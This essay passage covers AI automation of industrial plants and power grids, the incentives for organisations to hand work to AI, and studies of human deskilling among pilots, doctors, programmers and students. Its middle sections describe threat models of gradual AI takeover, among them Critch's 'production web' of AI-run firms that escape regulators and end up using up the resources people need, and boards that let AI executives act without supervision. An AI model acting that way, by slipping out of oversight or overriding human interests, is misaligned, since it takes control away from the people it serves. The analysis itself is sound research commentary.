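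It is also unclear how many of the 7,000 robots are doing productive work. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, said that many weren't, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate training data for AI. Yet the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* describes the same number as robots intended for uses beyond research and entertainment. It adds that humanoids often still need a person to control them remotely.

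Carmakers are among the main early users of humanoid robots, with pilots of a few robots or a few dozen per plant. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes one pilot at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a humanoid called Figure 02 loaded sheet-metal parts for 11 months in an area that BMW had prepared for it. It loaded 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, and worked an average of less than four hours a day. People nearby moved between tasks and dealt with anything outside its instructions. Carmakers almost never publish how long a person takes to do the same job, so the pilot is better evidence of the robot's endurance than of how its speed compares with a person's.

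In June 2026, eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* still described BMW's work with humanoids as testing. Renault, which has 11,000 conventional robots, plans to have 10 humanoids working by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later. Fully robotic car plants so far exist only in business plans, according to iDNES.cz's *Humanoidní roboti míří do automobilek*.

Carmakers keep trying to use humanoid robots because they designed most of their factories around human bodies. Rebuilding such a plant for conventional robots often costs more than the robots, but a humanoid could in principle work in the plant as it is.

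### Power-grid control rooms

A power grid has similar layers, but operators have less time because supply has to match demand from second to second. Protective relays disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second. Software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds, and other software schedules which stations will run. None of this requires machine learning. People in the control room approve maintenance, reroute power around overloaded lines and, as a last resort, cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

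Grid operators routinely use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and the forecasts affect how many power stations they keep ready. They have been more cautious about letting AI control the grid. RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, has held competitions since 2019 in which AI agents manage simulated networks. The 2021 competition called for agents that could warn an operator when they predicted they would fail. California's grid operator announced a trial in 2025 in which generative AI would read reports about out-of-service equipment. Neither project lets AI switch live lines. Grid companies don't disclose every system they use, so some may already let AI do more.

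### The operator who only watches

Adjusting valves at Yokkaichi was tedious, but it kept the operators informed about how the column behaved. Every 15 minutes, an operator checked the level, allowed for the weather, moved a valve and saw the effect. An operator who only watches can see the same numbers but has much less reason to think about them.

A good controller can also hide a worsening fault. Suppose dirt slowly builds up in the equipment that heats a column. The controller makes up for the lost heat by opening the steam valve a little further each day, and for weeks the temperature stays on target. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate, so the temperature falls and the operator gets her first alarm. She may have only a few minutes to respond. If she had been opening the valve by hand, she would probably have noticed the problem weeks earlier.

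Ordinary PID controllers can hide a fault in this way too. With a learned controller, the operator also has to tell a malfunction from a better strategy. During the 35-day test at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The movements turned out to be fine, but dangerous ones might not have looked any stranger.

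Accidents with conventional software show how much harm can result when operators have an outdated picture of their system. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The operators didn't know, and took the lack of alarms as a sign that all was well. Over the next hour and a half, three major power lines sagged into trees and shut off. People outside the company phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators had no alarms that matched these reports.

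By the time the operators realised their own system had failed, at about 3:42, all three lines were out and smaller ones were overloading. They had 24 minutes before another major line failed and set off a cascade that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators later concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout. The operators had the authority to do that, but they didn't know they needed to.

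AI might have helped them, for instance by detecting that the readings from the lines were changing while the alarms stayed silent. Automation can also free operators to watch the rest of the plant. Yokogawa says its controller reduced stress and helped prevent human error, and staff at Yokkaichi say they have learned new ways to use the valves by watching the controller.

But those staff already knew the column well, and fewer operators now have that background. The process engineer Gavin Halse writes on instrumentation.co.za that by 2026 many of the operators who knew their plants intimately had retired, leaving smaller, less experienced crews under more pressure. He worries that these crews will accept polished AI output without thinking it through.

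### Why adoption is slow

Safety rules are one obstacle. A company that relies on a shutdown system has to show that the system will rarely fail, perhaps no more than once in every hundred or thousand times the plant needs it. Engineers have accepted ways to show this for a valve or a short fixed program, but none as widely accepted for a neural network, which may meet conditions unlike anything in its training. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) says that AI makes robots harder to test and validate, and calls for clearly defined liability. Without it, a plant's owner, the AI supplier and the firm that installed the system could each blame the others for an accident.

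Old equipment is another obstacle. Singh notes that factories often contain machines from different suppliers and decades. Some have too few sensors or cannot accept commands from outside software, and replacing them may mean stopping production.

The risk of a rare but very expensive failure may be the hardest problem to deal with. If an AI controller saves $1 million a year but a serious accident would cost $500 million, the controller is worth having only if it causes less than one extra accident every 500 years. It would take a long time to establish this from experience. If failures happen at random, running a single column for four years without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates higher than about one every 16 months. Ruling out rates higher than one every 500 years would take about 1,500 years of operation without a failure, or one year at 1,500 similar plants.

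ENEOS avoided much of this problem by leaving the safety systems unchanged, so that a bad decision by the AI would probably waste steam or spoil some butadiene instead of causing an explosion. Other companies can do the same, and as more of them do, evidence will build up faster. Adoption could then speed up quite suddenly after years of little change.

### How much AI controls today

AI directly controls very little critical infrastructure as of October 2026. Nobody seems to have made a full count, so this judgment is based on known cases. Where AI acts alone, it usually has a narrow job and a conventional system to fall back on, as at Yokkaichi. Google, for example, has let AI control the cooling of some of its data centres since 2018, within limits its operators set. In power and water systems, AI mostly forecasts, detects anomalies and makes recommendations.

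If every machine-learning system in the world's power grids stopped working, operators would have worse forecasts and probably higher costs, but most people would still have electricity. If the conventional automation stopped too, the grids would begin to fail almost at once, because no crew could do the work of the relays and controllers by hand.

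## Why organisations keep handing over work

An organisation will usually hand over a task once it expects to save more than it loses. The caution of plant owners in the previous section fits this rule, because an explosion would ruin them. But an organisation counts only its own losses, so handovers can make sense for every organisation that makes them and still be bad for society.

### An outage that other people pay for

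Suppose an electricity company can save $1 million a year by letting AI run its control room, but doing so raises the yearly chance of a major outage by one percentage point. An outage would cost $300 million, but the company would bear only $50 million of that in repairs, fines and lost sales. Homes, hospitals and businesses would bear the rest.

The company's expected loss is 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million a year. Automation saves it $1 million a year, so it still gains $0.5 million, and its managers go ahead. Society's expected loss is 1% of $300 million, or $3 million a year, which is three times the saving. The company would refuse only if it had to bear more than $100 million of the $300 million loss.

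Economists call the cost to everyone else an externality, which Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines as a cost or benefit for a third party who isn't directly engaged in the activity. Careful managers who knew every number in the example could still automate and impose this cost.

Experience probably won't change their minds either. With an extra risk of 1% a year, about 90% of the companies that automate will go ten years without an extra outage. Each will have saved $10 million, and other companies will want to copy them. If 20 companies automate, they save $20 million a year between them, but they cause an extra outage about every five years, at an average cost of $60 million a year. The damage could be worse if all 20 use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, because power companies normally lend each other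 crews in an emergency and none would have anyone to lend.

### Critch's production web

A monopoly would make the same choice as the company in this example. Competition adds pressure, since a company that refuses to automate may not survive. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story about where this could lead.

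In one version, software companies sell assistants that help managers make more profitable decisions. The managers soon find that the software can do nearly all their work. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with each other because deals between them close faster. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

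Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. They also struggle to make a legal case against them, because the companies sell plenty of goods at very low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the web is harmful, people depend on it for their basic needs. In another version, some citizens ask their governments to shut it down, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. The web finally uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

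Critch also tells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and it ends the same way. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. Persuading one company to stop automating would likewise change little, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies.

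Some readers objected that AI managers who served a company's owners would warn them of the danger, since shareholders also need oxygen to survive. Critch replied that a board might begin by meeting regularly with its AI chief executive to tell it what the board wants. If the meetings made the company slower than its rivals, the board would tell the AI to proceed without meetings, even if the AI warned that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board might prefer that all the companies slow down, but they would have to reach an agreement, and antitrust law could make that difficult.

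This reply explains how loyal AI systems could end up with very little supervision, but not really why they would go on to destroy the air their owners breathe. The soft-takeoff scenario, however, needs only the loss of supervision, and this happened in a mild form at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Human review there declined as output grew, although the pressure came from the company's own output target and not directly from a rival.

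### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the different problem of why companies and governments serve ordinary people at all. One reason is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Another is that institutions need people's work, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more, though it is less visible.

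For over a century, about 60% of American economic output has gone to paying workers. They spend most of that money, so companies make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. Culture has depended on people too, because a movement that ruined its followers would eventually have no one left to spread it.

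AI could remove this need in all three areas. Companies could produce without workers and sell more and more to other automated companies. A government could live on taxes from AI profits and use AI for policing. AI systems could keep spreading an idea no matter how much it harmed the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment. People might keep getting richer while their influence shrinks, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems can use both more profitably.

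Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. The companies can also spend part of their profits lobbying for lower taxes.

The best evidence for this argument comes from states funded by oil. They need less tax from their citizens, and political scientists have found that this can make them less responsive to those citizens. But it doesn't always happen. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Courts, parties and habits of government can apparently survive for a long time after a state finds another source of money, although Norway still needs people to do nearly everything else.

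*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about people losing influence, which could happen even if every engineer still understood her plant. But understanding and influence are connected. Power workers have leverage because a strike could cause blackouts. Once AI can run the grid, they lose most of that leverage, and their employer loses a reason to keep people who could run it by hand.

Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons for handing over work that the outage example doesn't cover. Employers pay payroll taxes for people and must follow wage and safety rules. Few such rules apply to AI, so laws that protect workers also make AI look cheaper. Companies may also stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take. If the AI then arrives late, they'll have fewer qualified people and more reason to buy it as soon as they can.

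### Dependence that feeds itself

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a third route, which they call "erosion of control". Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI speeds up business and makes it more complicated, until people need more AI to keep up. AI systems begin with emails and administration and end up managing whole departments and supply chains. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential services without risking a collapse, partly because people have lost the skills to take over.

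Suppose a grid operator schedules 50 power stations, which its staff could do by telephone if they had to. It then uses AI to coordinate 500,000 home batteries and car chargers as well. The AI moves so much demand away from busy hours that the operator cancels plans for a new power station. Demand keeps growing. In the first year, the operator could have switched the AI off and paid a bit more for electricity. Ten years later, the AI does the same job, but switching it off on a cold evening would cause a blackout, because the operator has used up its spare capacity and never built the power station that might have prevented one.

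The three arguments would apply differently in a country with no foreign rivals whose government owned every company and wanted no competition between them. Critch's process would largely stop, because no company could lose customers by keeping its human managers. The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain, because the government could still stop needing its citizens' labour. The grid operator would still be unable to give up its batteries. Reducing competition would therefore help with only part of the problem, and the country would also have to preserve spare capacity and give people some power that doesn't depend on their usefulness.

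Under all three arguments, a slow change could end in a sudden failure. Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. Firms had spent years handing trading over to computers. That day, automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour.

After the crash, American regulators left trading automated but introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast. A public failure can therefore make automation safer while also making further automation easier to accept.

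### Will people resist?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out half of the process. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that both describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios mostly watch as AI takes over, but in the past people have often organised against machines that threatened their living. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

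Jedlička expects AI to provoke similar but not identical resistance, though he says its timing and character are hard to predict. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. Others will depend on AI companies for their income and defend them. Countries with different institutions will also adopt AI at different speeds, so he doubts that the whole world would enter the same condition at the same time.

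He describes a possible outcome he calls a "social singularity", in which people expect an overwhelming change in AI and react so strongly that they redirect its development before the change arrives. Predicting disempowerment could then help to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but they expect it to become less effective as states use AI to watch people and predict unrest. Jedlička's own examples give their view some support. He accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. If that takes twenty years, the protesters might win only after people have lost the ability to run the power stations.

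People also tend to resist losing jobs and freedom, but losing working understanding often threatens neither in an obvious way. When a power company automates a control room with 30 operators, it can let them retire one by one, which is unlikely to cause riots. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth slide is unlikely for society as a whole, but his argument is weaker for small, specialised crews whose work the public never sees.

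### Slow adoption and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect less conflict because they expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of an AI method, the products that use it, and the long period in which people adapt to those products. He expects the effects to unfold over decades. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, attributes some of the delay to companies having to build products, reorganise their work and comply with regulation.

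Narayanan and Kapoor think people and organisations will stay in control throughout, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. They also reject the idea that technology determines what society does with it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this rejection a core premise of their work. Jedlička shares it, although he expects far more upheaval.

The industrial cases in the previous section fit their view well. For six months, ENEOS let AI only recommend valve settings, and it kept its old safety systems afterwards. Software fits less well, since human review declined in little more than a year at the company He and colleagues studied.

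Critics dispute both parts of the view. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI won't be slow to spread, and that people can't rely on control alone and must also give AI systems the right goals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, that doesn't by itself prevent a loss of understanding, because in thirty years nearly every operator who learned the work by hand will have retired. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about supervision matters more, and it depends on what the supervisors know. Supervisors who approve whatever looks reasonable would still have authority over the work but would no longer understand it.

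### Liability, insurance, unions and regulators

The electricity company in the example would change its mind if it had to pay for more of the damage. Courts have been reluctant to require this. Julius Strauss fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building during New York's 1977 blackout and sued the power company, Consolidated Edison. New York's highest court ruled against him in 1985, although a jury in another case had found the company grossly negligent. Strauss's landlord, not Strauss, had the contract for electricity on the stairs, and the court didn't want to make the company liable to millions of people.

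New European rules, due to apply from December 2026, will make it easier for people to claim compensation from the makers of defective software, including AI. They cover injuries and damage to personal property, but not a factory's lost production, which could be a large part of the $300 million.

Insurance can't make a company account for harm it isn't liable for. An insurer that covers the company's $50 million would charge at least $0.5 million a year for the extra risk, and the company would still profit from automating. If the company were liable for the full $300 million, the premium would be at least $3 million and automation would lose money. Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A company with such an exclusion bears the risk itself,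 which might make it more careful than a cheap policy would.

Unions can block a handover directly. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that keeps a ban on fully automated terminals until 2030. It lets ports add partly automated equipment if they protect jobs. The contract gives strong protection in an essential industry, but it expires, and the union bargained for jobs, so a port could keep every worker and still let their skills decline.

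Regulators can require organisations to keep people involved. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency looked at whether airliners could cruise with one pilot at the controls while the other rested. It concluded that the research hadn't shown this to be as safe as having two. The agency thus held back automation that could have saved airlines money. The EU's AI Act will also require competent people to oversee AI that serves as a safety component in services such as water and electricity. These people must be able to override the AI, which is a weaker requirement than being able to run the service without it.

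### A bank that changed its mind

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. Union members said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

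In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, letting the workers stay if they chose. It admitted that it hadn't adequately considered everything relevant to the business, and that it still needed the jobs.

This shows that organisations can undo a handover when the AI does worse than they expected and someone has the power to object. But this handover was easy to undo because only weeks had passed, the 45 people still knew how to do the work, and the bank had other staff doing the same job. Callers also notice at once when they can't get help, whereas a control room can run for years before anyone needs its old operators. The bank also reversed the cuts because the bot hadn't replaced the workers. Stronger evidence against the scenario would be an organisation taking work back from an AI system that did it well, just to keep its people competent.

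### Competition between states

A country that requires companies to keep people in their control rooms may worry about falling behind countries that don't. In one version of Critch's story, some governments use looser rules to attract automated companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter governments then loosen their own rules or lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could become those where people have the least power. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps unless countries agree on them.

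But competition doesn't affect every industry equally. A phone factory can lose its customers to a cheaper one abroad, but a waterworks can't. Suppose a country of 100 million people has 500 power and water companies, and each spends the $1 million a year from the earlier example to keep a competent crew. Keeping all 500 crews would cost $5 per person a year. No rival could gain much of an advantage by saving that money, so the crews that matter most in an emergency may be among the easiest to protect.

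Military competition is harder to escape. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country can't take AI out of its armed forces without becoming an easy target. The same pressure could put more AI in the power grid's control rooms, because people may be too slow to defend the grid against attacks by AI. But a government that fears such attacks also has a reason to keep crews who can run the grid with the computers disconnected.

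States have sometimes agreed to limit a harm they were all causing. Chin describes how scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners might destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out in 1987, and it took effect two years later. A soft takeoff might leave enough time for a similar agreement. Some restraint is possible even without one, as when OpenAI paused part of its training in 2026. But compliance with an agreement to preserve human skills would be harder to check. Scientists can measure the banned chemicals in the air, which makes it hard to cheat for long, whereas inspectors would have to visit another country's power stations and watch the crews to find out whether they could still run them by hand.

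## How people lose skills they no longer practise

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant can increase the skill its operators need. Engineers automate the work they know how to specify and leave people the rest, mostly faults and unusual conditions, which are the hardest parts of the job. Operators used to prepare for these by running the plant every day, but automatic controllers now run it.

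An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the process swings around the target. According to Bainbridge, experts who have spent a long time only watching an automatic controller may have become beginners again. They also take over when something is already wrong, so if the temperature starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they are handling it badly.

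Watching more closely won't prevent this. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, which the FirstEnergy operators failed to do in 2003.

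Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. At one automated plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were there, apparently because they felt the lack of practice themselves.

### Three kinds of loss

Bainbridge's paper describes three different processes that people often lump together. The fastest is loss of awareness, when a person no longer knows what the system is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was behaving. Someone who takes over because of an alarm starts without that feel, however skilled she is. She can recover it by checking the plant and thinking, if she has enough time before she must act.

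Deskilling usually takes months or years, and only practice reverses it. Never-skilling affects people who start a job after it has been automated. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills. Someone who never learned a skill has nothing to refresh, so a teacher has to start from the beginning.

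All three can occur at once in a real emergency, so accidents are poor evidence about any one of them. Experiments can separate them better.

### Pilots

Computers have done much of the flying on airliners for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested what pilots could still do without the computers. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator and turned off different parts of the automation.

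The pilots could still steer without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows a pilot which way to steer. Only two said they even sometimes practised with both off, yet when the pilots flew the arrival that way, they went off course on only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet five times in 48, compared with once on autopilot, but that difference could easily be chance.

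The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. The researchers asked them to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, a skill none of them had been practising. Nearly all still remembered how to tune the equipment and could reach the beacon, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point where a pilot who can't land must break off the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

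The researchers then made instruments fail without the usual warnings. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 kept following it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. In the last test, every airspeed reading was false. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest.

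About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. On autopilot, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew fully by hand. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors. This suggests that a pilot who keeps following what the computer does may hold on to the skill, though less careful pilots may also both daydream more and navigate worse.

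The sample of sixteen volunteers was small, and nobody had given them the same tests earlier in their careers, so some may never have been very good at beacon navigation. In a 1971 experiment that the researchers cite, Mengelkoch and others measured loss directly by training pilots until they were proficient and testing them again after four months without flying. The pilots showed the same split as the volunteers tested forty years later: they kept most of their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations had deteriorated significantly.

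### Air France 447

False airspeed readings have also caused a real disaster. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The readings were wrong for about a minute, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was otherwise flying normally, and the pilots could probably have kept it safe by holding roughly the same nose angle and thrust. Instead, one of the two copilots pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

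The French investigators found that the copilots in this case had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with false airspeed readings there. That is closer to never-skilling than to forgetting how to fly, which is how people often describe the case. The crew also lost awareness of what the plane was doing, after hours of not needing to steer it.

The plane's design also made things worse. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. A crew with plenty of manual practice might have been confused too.

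### Doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor searches. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at what happens when doctors who use such a system have to work without it.

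Four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from the roughly three months before its introduction and the rest from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards on days without it.

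The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reported that detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the decline. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and so did the season. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the effect, but other differences could remain. The doctors may also have been busier after the AI arrived, and tired doctors probably miss more. There were 795 eligible examinations before it arrived and 1,382 afterwards, 734 of them with AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

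Some critics accepted the result but objected to calling it deskilling. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it "skill reallocation", arguing that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths might give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They thought this would become unsafe only if hospitals let doctors' unaided skills fall too far. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed proper trials.

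One such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

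The two studies can both be right, because they measured at different times. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, "deskilling" might be the wrong word, since the doctors would have picked up a habit of waiting for the box on the screen and then dropped it. An earlier study by Troya and others, which both sides cite, found that doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on.

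The Norwegian result is also consistent with a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. About 17 months had passed by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling among the less experienced doctors. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

Other studies have had results similar to the Norwegian trial's or more favourable to AI. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and others, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors and used existing records.

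### Programmers

Researchers in medicine have mostly studied whether experts lose skills they already had. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers who use AI learn new ones. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them two small tasks that required it. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

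The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 100 such experiments. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group ran into a median of one error during the tasks, compared with three for people without AI, who probably learned to debug by having to fix more errors themselves.

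Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
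| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%, so the harm in this experiment was concentrated in half of the AI users. But participants chose their own methods, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in the library. The 86% average is also weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

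The experiment lasted about an hour, whereas people learn their trade over years. Participants had no reason to care about Trio afterwards, and someone who needed it again the next week might catch up quickly. But the participants used a chat assistant built on a 2024 model, and Shen and Tamkin expect greater harm from coding agents, which require even less of the user. In early versions of the study, 25% to 35% of the participants asked not to use AI used it anyway.

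Surveys of working programmers have had mixed results. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and less often stepped through it with a debugger. They reported practically no change in how often they found and fixed bugs. Choudhuri surveyed 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), and about 37% described taking on work that had been beyond them before. Some said they had learned new skills from AI.

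Most of the junior developers quoted in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. One expected never to be as good a programmer as someone who grew up without AI.

All of this evidence is self-reported. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined how people actually practised and found a difference between cohorts of users that is consistent with practising with AI, but its tests do not establish that AI caused the difference.

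### Students

The largest of these experiments took place in a Turkish high school. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics in one of three ways (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, PNAS, 2025). One group used only their notes and textbook. Another could also ask an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had a tutor version of the same model, with hints teachers had prepared and instructions not to give away the answer.

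During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and students who had used the tutor scored about the same as them.

The tutor therefore avoided most of the harm, but it didn't help either. Students who used it did more than twice as well in practice but no better in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have misjudged both versions, as the students did. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment judged their own learning more accurately. The AI group reported learning less, and some wished they had paid more attention.

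Smaller studies have found similar effects. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote programs with AI and 26 without. Right afterwards, 24% of the AI users couldn't recall a single line of their own code, compared with 4% of the others. Two days later the figures were 41% and 4%. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task, which may explain some of the difference. Recalling a line of code is also very different from being able to repair a program.

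In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. People chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

Better AI tutors may improve learning as well as avoid harm. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a learning tool whose users, in a test run by its developers, gained about half a standard deviation more knowledge in a session than users of a plain AI assistant. The tool's advantage over an ordinary model acting as a teacher was smaller and could have been chance, so much of the benefit might come from having the AI teach instead of answer.

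### How fast skills go and come back

Most of the clear experimental results concern never-skilling, because the programmers and the students had not yet learned the material. The evidence on how quickly people lose skills they already have comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, where a difference appeared within three months, and the experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months.

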